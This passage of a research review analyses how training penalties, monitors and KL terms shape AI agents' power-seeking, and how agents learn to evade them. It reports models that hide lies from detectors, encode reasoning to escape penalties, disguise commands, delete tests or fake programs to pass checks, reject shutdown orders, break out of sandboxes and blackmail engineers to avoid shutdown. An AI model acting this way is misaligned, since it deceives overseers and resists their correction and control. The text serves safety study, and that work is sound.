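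Cundy and Gleave's experiments show that language models can learn to conceal in this way. They used their lie detector to label training examples for a language model with 8 billion parameters. An undetected lie had a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector caught lies at random with probability p, lying would have an expected reward of 2 − 3p, which is higher than the reward for the truth only when p is below a third. Yet when the detector caught fewer than about 75% of the lies in the training data, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. The model had learned which lies escape detection, so the average detection rate greatly overstated how well the penalty would deter lying.

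The same experiments also produced honest models. A detector that caught more than 90% of lies usually led to honesty, as did a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Training only on ready-made answers, rather than on answers the model generated during training, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave conclude that training with a detector can work under the right conditions, although the incentive to tell an undetected lie remains.

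Hochberg found some encouraging evidence in 266 published training runs. The models earned reward for passing a visible coding test while other tests stayed hidden, and they could be penalized for apparent deception, as measured by a probe of their internal activity. Without the penalty, the pass rate on the visible test ended more than 30 percentage points above the pass rate on all the tests in 72% of runs. With penalty weights of 1, 3 and 10, that share fell to 53%, 34% and 14%. But a low probe score did not reliably indicate a small gap, since 33 of the 67 runs that passed two checks based on the probe still had a gap of more than 10 points.

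Penalties on a model's written reasoning are risky because that text is one of the few places where reviewers can see a plan before the model acts on it. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) shows that a model can respond to such penalties by continuing the same reasoning in coded form. Developers still use these penalties. In *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), a safe answer has a reward of 0.6, which drops to −0.4 if the reasoning behind it contains harmful content. A model could avoid losing that 1 point by reasoning safely or by leaving the harmful part unwritten. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, includes a penalty of 0.6 for empty reasoning because a model might otherwise omit its reasoning to satisfy the safety rules. This discourages the model from leaving its reasoning blank but doesn't ensure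 that what it writes is honest.

A model's reasoning can become less informative even without a penalty on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to repair code learned to exploit the visible tests and almost stopped mentioning this in its reasoning. So when a violation disappears from the reasoning, developers can't conclude that the model has stopped committing it, or that a penalty taught the model to hide it.

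In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents tried to defeat a check that they wrongly expected. Gans and Holden write that many agents already had the answers they needed but kept attacking other systems because they thought a scorer would examine how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's grader did not examine this. According to Hochberg, agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined, though OpenAI said that this did not affect the logs its monitors use. Hochberg cautions that the incident doesn't show that earlier penalties had taught the agents to conceal their actions.

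Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that incentives produce such behaviour. If breaking a safety rule earns more reward than obeying it, even after penalties, training favours agents that treat the rule as an obstacle to get around, and more training can make them better at evading the monitor. Baum argues that better monitoring helps but leaves developers in a contest where even one loss may be unacceptable. The argument depends on violations earning more than compliance after penalties. In the running example, they don't when the discovery rate is 5% and the penalty is 3, as long as the agent can't reduce the discovery rate.

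One way to protect the discovery rate is to keep some monitors out of training. Hochberg reports that OpenAI leaves the rewards of flagged training samples unchanged, because penalising them could teach models to conceal. But monitors kept out of training supply no penalty, so Hochberg suggests using one monitor for the penalty and a second, which works differently, as a check. Suppose an agent conceals cheating in 20% of episodes, and the first monitor catches 10% of these while the second catches 60%. The first flags 2% of all episodes and the second flags 12%, and this gap reveals the concealment. The check fails if the same concealment evades both monitors.

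Developers can also make concealment less rewarding. In Hochberg's model, removing the reward for all cheating, detected or not, gives the agent no reason to hide it. Rewarding honest reports can also help, and OpenAI has begun to reward models for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely. If the agent in the running example earned 5 for reporting an opportunity to acquire power and leaving it alone, acquiring power would be worth only 4.9 more than reporting the opportunity. At a detection rate of 10%, the break-even penalty would fall from 99 to 49. Developers would have to verify a sample of the reports, since an agent could otherwise earn the 5 by inventing opportunities.

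## How training turns a penalty into behaviour

An accurate penalty above the break-even point can still have little effect. It changes an agent only through training updates, and its effective size in those updates can differ greatly from the value developers set.

### From an episode to an update

Most language-model agents learn by policy gradients. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with better results than expected become more likely and the others less likely. This difference from expectation, called the advantage, is the return from an action onwards minus the average return from the same situation.

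Suppose the agent in the running example acquires power in one episode in 1,000 and receives a one-off penalty of 15 each time. The penalty exceeds the gain of 9.9, so the acquisition has an advantage of about −5.1 and training makes it less likely. The penalty also lowers the return from every earlier step, so training discourages the actions that led up to the acquisition, such as searching for a password. Because the penalty applies only once, it does not discourage the agent from keeping or using the power afterwards.

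Language-model training often gives one reward to a whole text instead of rewarding each step separately. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that this amounts to giving the same reward to each of the text's tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. If one action out of 100 incurs a penalty, training discourages the other 99 equally. These errors average out because the harmless actions also occur in episodes without a penalty, but that takes more data. A good outcome can also outweigh a violation. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, points out that an episode with a goal score of 8 and a safety violation can have a higher advantage than a safe episode with a score of 5.

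Discounting also shrinks a late penalty. When gamma is 0.99, a penalty of 15 that arrives 500 steps after the acquisition counts for only about 0.1. Without discounting, the penalty keeps its full weight, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) always sets gamma to 1 for language models. But the gains then keep their full weight too, so with 1,000 steps left in the episode, the power is worth 100 instead of 9.9.

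### What normalisation does to a penalty's size

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It runs several episodes from the same prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage = (episode's reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The division keeps updates at a steady size, but it also removes most of the information about a penalty's size. The table shows a group of eight episodes from the running example. The agent acquires power in one episode, and the other seven are identical.

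| One-off penalty | Net gain from acquiring | Advantage before division | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 2.47 |
| 9.8 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.47 |
| 15 | −5.1 | −4.5 | −2.47 |
| 1,000 | −990.1 | −866 | −2.47 |

A penalty of 9.8 almost cancels the gain, but training still encourages the acquisition as strongly as it would with no penalty. A penalty of 1,000 deters it no more than one of 15. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gives (n − 1)/√n as the upper limit on any advantage in a group of n episodes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two episodes per group, the advantages depend only on which episode has the higher reward, not on the size of the difference.

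An oversized penalty also weakens the training signal from the task reward. In the last row the standard deviation is about 350, so dividing by it would shrink a difference of 1 in task reward between two honest episodes to about 0.003. If all eight episodes acquire the power, subtracting the average cancels the penalty.

Normalisation can also magnify a tiny reward. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text game, with a reward of 10 for success and a small extra reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. The extra reward's step-by-step amounts mostly cancelled when summed, so it could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. But every run that kept the extra reward under normalisation ended with agents that predicted almost perfectly and completed almost no tasks. Early in training, many groups contained only failed episodes, so the extra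 reward was the main difference between episodes in a group, and normalisation's division scaled that difference up. Cutting the extra reward's coefficient to a tenth did not help, but removing only the division brought performance back to the level of runs without the extra reward.

A small penalty for requesting access might also dominate the training signal while an agent is still failing its tasks, and teach it to avoid access altogether. Wang's control runs included an equally small penalty for invalid actions and did not collapse, so this outcome is not inevitable. Learned penalties carry a related risk. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that when scores are noisy and close together, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the noise, and removing the division improves results.

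Normalising rewards and penalties separately before weighting them keeps more of the distinction. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that this improved training on several language tasks. It also found that raising the weight on a difficult goal may not change behaviour much, because the model keeps optimising for the easier one.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) used a driving benchmark to compare combining the reward and penalties before normalising with normalising each part separately first. Adaptive multipliers were meant to keep the car on the drivable area in 99% of scenes. When the researchers combined the parts before normalising, the multiplier for this rule rose almost to its maximum, yet compliance stayed below target. It ended at 89% on real scenes, up from 79% before reinforcement learning. Normalising each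 part separately brought compliance to 93%, which was still below target.

Normalising the reward and the cost separately gives them the same maximum advantage. If the cost has a higher weight than the reward, episodes that acquire power therefore have a negative advantage on average, regardless of how much the power is worth or how long the horizon is. The group must include at least one episode without an acquisition, because otherwise the cost is the same in every episode and cancels.

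### A penalised step in one episode in 1,000

Suppose each update uses 100 groups of eight episodes, and the agent acquires power in one episode in 1,000. About 45% of updates then contain no such episode. When one does occur, normalisation keeps its advantage from falling below −2.47, so developers can't fully make up for the rarity of these episodes with a larger penalty.

A penalty has less effect on rare behaviour, even without normalisation. If the agent acquires power with probability p, the penalty's average push against this is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 250 times smaller when p is 1 in 1,000 than when it is 1 in 2. In a simple model where training adjusts a single number for this decision, reducing p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 takes about as much training as reducing it from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000. Training can therefore make power acquisition rare fairly quickly, but it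 takes far longer to make it much rarer.

If the penalty is too small, the same arithmetic makes the rate rise slowly at first and then rapidly. Half of the training needed to raise the rate from 0.1% to 50% happens before it reaches 0.2%, so developers watching it would see almost no change for a long time.

Random variation adds to the difficulty. If the returns of ordinary episodes have a standard deviation of 20, a net loss of 5.1 reaches two standard errors only after about 62 acquisitions, which take about 62,000 episodes. With a penalty of 100 and no normalisation, a single acquisition would stand out. So a penalty well above the break-even point can speed up learning, even though the best policy is the same as with a penalty just above it.

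Developers can also build training scenarios in which the agent is more likely to take the rare step. If it acquires power in one in ten of those episodes, the average push is about 90 times stronger. Networks use the same parameters in similar situations, so what the agent learns there may carry over to ordinary episodes, depending on how similar they are to the training scenarios.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

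Language-model training usually includes another per-step penalty, for diverging from a reference model. This is often a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the penalty on each token as

β × [log(probability under the trained model) − log(probability under the reference model)]

The average of the bracket is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reward model's score is usually given at the end of a response, while this penalty applies to every token.

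The KL penalty applies even to ways of gaining power that reviewers would miss, because nobody has to recognise a violation. But a large enough return from power can outweigh it. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies the reference probability of each option by e^(return/β), where β is the penalty's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model in the running example acquires power with probability 0.001. The trained agent then acquires it about 95% of the time if β is 1, and about 0.7% of the time if β is 5. If the discount factor gamma is 0.999, β has to be about 50 to keep the probability that low, which also limits useful learning.

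Most of the penalty comes from wording. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the penalty is summed over the hundreds of tokens in a passage of reasoning, while a single decision contributes one small term. An agent could therefore stay close to the reference model in nearly everything it writes and differ in the one token that approves an administrator account.

Implementation details can also weaken the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the simplest estimate of the divergence gives the correct gradient on average if developers subtract it from the reward. If they put it in the training loss instead, its gradient averages to zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect.

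In practice the coefficient β is sometimes tiny. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a β of 0.001 on mathematics problems with a loophole in the reward. The model began exploiting the loophole within about 50 steps. Its score without the loophole peaked at 0.505 and fell to 0 by the end of the second pass through the data. Restricting updates to directions learned from a short run on clean data kept that score above 0.5. The comparison does not show whether a larger β would also have worked.

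### Small changes in action, large changes in state

A penalty on changes in an agent's actions can stay small even when those changes greatly alter the states it reaches. Suppose a reference policy acquires lasting power with probability 0.01% at each step, and training raises this to 1%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the share of discounted time in which the agent has power rises from about 1% to 50%. The average KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions is only 0.018, while the KL divergence between their state distributions is about 1.6.

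Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed penalising differences in occupancy measures instead, which cover the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. They considered a proxy reward that correlates with the true objective on the situations a trusted base policy encounters. If r is that correlation, and improvements are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

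true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence (χ²) measures the difference between the two occupancy measures and rises steeply when a policy often visits states that the base policy rarely reaches. In the example above, its square root is about 4.9. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would have to improve by about 2.2 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement in the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, with few exceptions, penalties on action differences cannot provide a general guarantee of this kind.

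In a simulation of a patient with diabetes, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the trained policy tended to give slightly less of it. Its actions stayed close to those of the base policy, but the patient's typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

The other tests covered self-driving cars in traffic, pandemic restrictions, a tomato-watering robot that could make dry plants look watered, and a language model with a learned reward. For each kind of penalty, the table shows performance on the true objective with the best version and weight. Higher scores are better.

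| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Not tested |

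Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one, but they differed in how much useful learning they allowed. Penalising actions gave little or no improvement over the base policy in the glucose and pandemic tasks, while penalising occupancy helped in both. The two penalties are equivalent for the language model, because each episode was a single response. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools over many turns, which is where power acquisition matters most.

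These results make both methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because the researchers chose the best weights using the true objective, which developers normally can't measure. The occupancy method is also harder to compute. It needs a second network that learns to tell the two policies' states apart, and that network's output becomes a penalty at each step. For lasting power, this works much like a holding penalty, since every step with the power is spent in a state the base policy rarely or never reaches. But the method also penalises harmless departures from the base policy, and it won't discourage any power that the base policy already uses.

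### When no weight separates improvement from exploitation

Laidlaw and colleagues asked whether a penalised policy could improve on the base policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, applied a stricter test, asking whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true objective above both a safe reference policy and one that exploited the reward. They tested four gridworlds with ten training runs each, two ways of turning learned values into policies, and two measures of occupancy difference. A suitable weight existed in only 42 of the 160 cases, and in none of the cases from one gridworld.

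Suppose the penalty is a weight multiplied by a policy's distance from the safe policy. The safe policy earns 10, an improved policy earns 14 at distance 4, and an exploiting policy earns 30 at distance 6. The improved policy beats the safe one only if the weight is below 1, and beats the exploiting one only if the weight is above 8, so no weight makes it the best of the three. If the exploiting policy earns more than the improved one and is also closer to the safe policy, raising the weight only increases its advantage over the improved one.

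The test compared three finished policies and did not train new ones under each penalty, so a compromise policy might still have done well. That may explain why Laidlaw and colleagues got good results for tomato watering, where Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable weight in at most 30% of runs. The finding is still a serious problem for penalties on novelty, because gaining power and learning to do a job much better can both take an agent far from its reference policy.

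Opryshko and colleagues instead filter the experiences the agent learns from. For each surprising experience, their method simulates further training with and without it, and discards the experience if including it leads to behaviour that scores lower under the agent's current value estimates. In all seven tasks they tried, this performed nearly as well as training on the true objective. The method worked less well when they kept the rejected experiences and replaced their rewards with large penalties. The penalties kept the agent from learning the exploits in simulated training, which made later exploits harder to detect. The filter also needs a starting set of experiences with no exploitation in it.

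### What training produces

Comparing penalties with gains shows what an objective favours, but researchers disagree about whether a trained agent pursues that objective. Turner, who led the work on POWER, has argued since 2022 that policy-gradient training does not normally produce agents whose main goal is reward. A reward changes the network by strengthening the computations that led to it. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens its routines for spotting and picking up rubbish, without necessarily making it want reward. Proofs that learning converges on the best policy assume that the agent explores thoroughly, which no real system does.

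If Turner is right, an early penalty might prevent power-seeking from developing, even if the penalty is smaller than the break-even figure. An unskilled agent with an administrator account might earn only 0.01 more per step, which is worth about 1 at a gamma of 0.99. A penalty of 2 would then discourage it from creating accounts, and it might never discover that a skilled agent could gain 9.9.

Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it. Language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen existing reward-focused reasoning. He distinguishes reward-seeking from exploiting a badly specified task, such as hard-coding the answers to a test, which language models often do.

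The opposing argument starts from the same update rule. Reinforcement learning rewards an action for what follows, including anything the agent later does with access the action gave it, whereas training a model to predict text does not reward a prediction for its effects on later text. Long and varied tasks therefore favour agents that plan for outcomes over agents with fixed habits. An agent that plans would treat a penalty as one more consequence, and might avoid the penalised action only where it expects the penalty to apply.

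Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that such agents could differ in which reward they pursue. Some might seek reward over the whole episode. Others might consider only the return from the current action onwards, so a penalty from earlier in the episode would no longer influence them. The two kinds behave identically when a single reward arrives at the end, as is standard for language models.

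One of Opryshko and colleagues' gridworlds is a small test of the early-penalty idea. An agent first trained with a supervisor who was always present and penalised it for taking a shortcut, then with the supervisor present only half the time. With an ordinary learning algorithm, the agent lost its earlier restraint and exploited the missing penalty. With the filter, it kept avoiding the shortcut, because its early value estimates determined which new experiences it could learn from. The ordinary algorithm's failure counts against relying on early penalties alone, but that algorithm learned explicit value estimates, and Turner's argument mainly concerns policy gradients.

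Wang's collapsed agents fit Turner's view better. They gave up a reward of 10 for one worth at most 0.1, which no competent reward-seeking planner would do. Withdrawing the extra reward early enough prevented the collapse, but none of the later interventions Wang tried reversed it. The order in which an agent receives rewards can therefore shape its behaviour in ways that the final objective doesn't predict.

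Evidence from language models gives the planning view more support. When the lie detector was weak, Cundy and Gleave's models avoided only the lies it could catch. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to defeat a check that did not exist. A habit of avoiding penalties could not easily explain that, since the agents must have believed something about how they would be scored. This does not show that reward was their ultimate goal, because an agent might care about its score for other reasons.

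Redwood Research suggests testing for reward-seeking by honestly offering a model control of its own training process in an isolated environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept and set that reward to the maximum. But if developers then penalise models for accepting, training may only teach them to disbelieve the offer. The models would still seek reward, and the test would no longer detect it.

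## Tests of power-seeking in games and language-model agents

The robot benchmarks vary the penalty, but a robot gains from a violation for only a few steps. Other researchers have measured power-seeking itself, first in text games and more recently in language models that operate computers. Their results show how often agents seek power and whether some kinds of penalty reduce it, but give less evidence about whether the necessary penalty grows with the horizon.

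### MACHIAVELLI

Pan and colleagues released the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023. It has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which a player reads a passage and picks one of several actions. Each game awards points and achievements. Separate labels record whether an action involves deception, stealing, killing or other ethical violations, whether it harms other characters, and how much power it involves.

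The power measure has four parts: physical energy, money, effects on other characters' well-being, and social influence. An agent's score is the sum of all four over every scene in a playthrough, averaged over several playthroughs. This seems to measure the influence an agent exerts more than the options it has. For example, obtaining a key but never using it might add little to an agent's score. An agent whose game ends early may also score lower because its total covers fewer scenes.

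Pan and colleagues compared an agent trained only for points with one that also had an "artificial conscience". A language model predicted whether each available action was immoral, harmful to others or power-seeking, and the agent subtracted a fixed penalty for each prediction above a threshold:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ × [1 if action a is flagged in scene s, otherwise 0]

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s, so the penalty is subtracted from the estimated return rather than the reward. Either way, to deter the agent from taking a single opportunity to gain power, the penalty must exceed the difference between the returns from taking it and from passing it up.

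In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of agent again on ten of the benchmark's 30 test games. The table shows points as a percentage of the maximum. Power and violations are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100 on each.

| Agent | Points | Power | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 164 | 162 |
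| Trained with the penalty | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 7B, a small language model | 12.8% | 101 | 104 |
| Llama 2 7B with an ethical prompt | 12.4% | 99 | 97 |

Training the agent to score points raised its power by 64% over random play. A fixed penalty, based on a learned detector, removed about 90% of that increase, while the agent lost only 7% of its points. This is some of the best evidence in LeCun's favour. The language models also stayed near the random level of power, but they played hardly better than chance.

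The penalty weights were only 1, 1 and 2 for the three kinds of prediction, so an action flagged on all three lost at most 4 from its estimated return. The penalty still worked, which suggests that harmful options in these games rarely had a long-run advantage much larger than that. Mujtaba and colleagues also left out two test games with more than 2,000 scenes to save training time, and early power may have the most time to produce benefits in those games. They tested only one set of weights against no penalty, so their results don't show how large the penalty must be to work.

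### Reshaping choices after training

Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the trained agent as it is and changes how it picks actions during play. They trained a classifier for each kind of behaviour, such as killing or seeking money, on other games in the benchmark. The classifiers were right about 89% of the time on average. At each scene, the method mixes two sets of probabilities:

probability of an action = (1 − α) × the agent's probability + α × the classifiers' probability

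The classifiers give a higher probability to actions that seem free of the unwanted behaviour. The agent plays as trained when α is 0, and the classifiers alone determine its actions when α is 1.

| Agent | Points | Power | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points, α = 0 | 29.7% | 164 | 162 |
| α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 96 | 100 |
| α = 1 | 11.9% | 88 | 95 |

At an α of 0.5, power fell by 67 points and violations by 62. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method produces more ethical behaviour than the penalty applied in training, and on these totals it does. But their method lowered the game score by 14 percentage points, compared with 2 for the training penalty. On these figures the training penalty looks like the better trade-off, unless retraining is impossible or developers need to change the priorities often.

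The formula suggests why the method hurts performance so much. The classifiers don't measure whether an action helps the agent win, so when no action is objectionable, they spread their probability over all of them. If there are four harmless actions and the trained agent picks the best one 97% of the time, mixing in equal probabilities at an α of 0.5 reduces this to 61%, with no ethical benefit. A penalty on flagged actions would not change the agent's choice in this case.

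Mixing does have one advantage for long horizons. Unlike a fixed penalty, it guarantees a limit on an action's probability however much the action is worth, because the agent's own probability for the action can't exceed 1. If the classifiers give a power-seeking action a probability of 0.1 and α is 0.5, the mixture gives it at most 0.55, whether the power is worth 10 or 10 million.

But the guarantee applies to each choice separately. If the same opportunity remains open and the agent draws its action from the mixture each time, it has a 98% chance of taking the power within five steps. If the classifiers alone control the agent's choices, a probability of 0.1 per step still gives an 88% chance within 20 steps. A method that makes violations unlikely at each step can therefore work poorly when the agent keeps any power it gains, even if it works well against lies in a game.

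Mujtaba and colleagues also found that when steering raised or lowered killing, physical harm or power, deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction. They suggest this happens because the games often offer a milder violation as the alternative to a serious one, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him. A penalty on power could similarly push an agent towards deception, which can help it hide later gains in power.

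Another experiment used the method in reverse, to encourage violations by agents trained with the penalty. Deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the levels of agents trained without the penalty. So restraint learned from a penalty offers little protection against someone who controls how the agent picks its actions.

### SysAdmin

Unlike a player in a text game, a language-model agent on a real computer can acquire actual power by typing a command. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven language models control of an isolated Linux system and ten administration tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. Every task had a legitimate solution, but the model could also gain more than the task required. For example, while configuring remote logins, it could add its own key to the root account and keep access permanently.

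The researchers varied two one-sentence warnings in the instructions, one that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests and one that reviewers would look for shortcuts. They tried all four combinations ten times with each model, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Another language model judged the logs and flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking. People reviewed its findings and agreed with it on 40, or 1.4% of the total.

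The table gives the corrected rate for power-seeking, and the judge's uncorrected average scores for two other problems.

| Model | Power-seeking | Specification gaming | Resistance to goal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 8.4% | 34% |
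| Grok 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 30% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Specification gaming means passing the test without doing the task. GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after struggling for 15 turns, and GPT-5 mini built a fake database program that gave the answers the tests expected. Grok 4 Fast almost never cheated, apparently because it gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns.

The power-seeking rates are low, and the highest may be an overestimate. Gemini 2.5 Pro often started on the next task in the queue before anyone had assigned it, which Azarm and colleagues attribute partly to hallucination. The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking overall. The uncorrected rate was 1% with the threat alone and 2% with neither sentence. However, when Claude Opus 4.6 was under the threat and its pass rate was below 70%, it went back to repair earlier tasks and said it was doing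 so to avoid termination.

Other choices by the researchers lower the measured rates. They told the judge not to count unneeded administrator commands where using them was standard practice. They also left resistance to goal changes out of the power-seeking score, though their definition includes resisting termination. Partway through a run, they sent a security alert with a valid code, telling the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempted manipulation, partly because they arrived as user messages rather than system messages. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message, though no system for signing messages existed. Legitimate operators therefore couldn't reliably stop the agent, although suspicion of unexpected orders can be sensible because attackers send them too.

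A low rate per task is also less reassuring when the power lasts. If an agent had an independent 1.4% chance of gaining lasting access in each task, it would have a 51% chance of gaining it at least once in 50 tasks.

Power-seeking was more common in longer attempts, occurring at a rate of 8.7% when a model used 16 to 20 turns on a task and 1% when it used five or fewer. The difference may not be an effect of the horizon, because the researchers didn't assign the number of turns. They treated turn count as a sign of difficulty, and a model that does things nobody asked for will also use more turns. They consider their runs too short to give power much chance to become useful, and suggest tests that last days or weeks.

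### Training stages and instrumental goals

SysAdmin compares finished models from different companies, which differ in too many ways for the comparison to show the effect of training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) instead follows one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers published copies from several stages of its training. The model first learned from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker rewarded correct solutions in areas such as mathematics and coding.

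At each stage, the researchers gave the model the 76 prompts of InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that covers evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception and two kinds of concealment. The model only wrote what it would do, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the behaviour being tested.

| Stage | Answers judged instrumental | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25% | 16–36% |
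| After comparisons | 38% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, final | 12% | 5–20% |

Rewarding correct outcomes therefore didn't steadily increase instrumental behaviour in this model. A larger model in the same family also had a lower rate of this behaviour at the end of reinforcement learning (22%) than after learning from example answers (36%).

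The break-even arithmetic suggests a simple explanation. A model that gets one reward for solving one mathematics problem has no later steps at which extra computers or continued operation could increase its reward, so training gives it little incentive to seek them. Alparslan and colleagues make a similar suggestion about the checker's narrow scope. Other explanations are less reassuring. The model may have become less likely to write such plans but no less inclined to follow them. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which could hide part of a plan if the later versions reasoned for longer.

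The figures are fairly rough, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at step 200 and 88% at the end. Prompts can also matter more than training. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) applied the same benchmark to a different model, Qwen3-30B Instruct. The rate was 82% with a short addition to the prompt that encouraged instrumental behaviour and 3% with one that discouraged it.

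This is also not a clean comparison of outcome rewards with preference training, because the model went through the stages in order, each building on the last. Olmo may also be an unusually mild case. OpenAI and Apollo Research developed a test for reward-seeking that uses synthetic documents to teach a model what its grader likes and what some other authority likes, then checks which one the model tries to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect that OpenAI and Apollo had reported.

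Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 environments known to reward cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems to complete its tasks. Before this training, it did not misbehave to the same degree. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, a model trained this way attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did.

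In the other experiment, Anthropic's researchers made some tasks impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. They continued training a partly trained copy of Claude Mythos 5 with more of these tasks, then measured how readily it made excuses for crossing a boundary, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released version of Mythos 5, trained without these tasks, ended at about 4.1.

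Together, these experiments suggest that the behaviour that training rewards at one boundary affects how an agent acts at others, which is encouraging for penalties. But the released Mythos 5 also differed in that its training penalised unnecessary questions to the user, which could have made it less inclined to check whether an action was allowed. Neither experiment varied the size of the rewards or penalties.

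### Incidents and long tasks

Real incidents involve longer tasks but offer no controlled comparison. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the models continued the exercise past real boundaries, often explaining away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the exercise or attempts to hide. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Baum's incentive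 argument would explain such behaviour. Baum adds that agents may learn to obey safety rules only in situations that resemble alignment training. Both explanations are plausible, but the incidents can't confirm them, because Anthropic found no single root cause and nobody has shown whether training penalised these actions, or by how much.

Business simulations could be a better test, because a model can invest early earnings to earn more later. In one case from Anthropic's assessment, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business evaluation, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. A single case can't show whether a longer simulation or a smaller penalty would have made price-fixing more likely.

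Power-seeking depends heavily on the setting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Those tests put the models in a contrived dilemma, whereas SysAdmin gave them routine work. An overall rate of power-seeking therefore means little without a description of what the agent stood to gain.

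### What a direct test would vary

To find out whether per-step penalties can outweigh long-horizon incentives, researchers would have to train agents with several penalty sizes and horizons while keeping everything else the same. None of the studies described here does this.

| Study | What differs between conditions | Varies a training penalty? | Varies the horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACHIAVELLI agents | Penalty present or absent | Yes, but only one set of weights | No |
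| Mujtaba and colleagues' reshaping | Weight of the classifiers during play | No | No |
| Azarm and colleagues | Warnings in the instructions | No | No |
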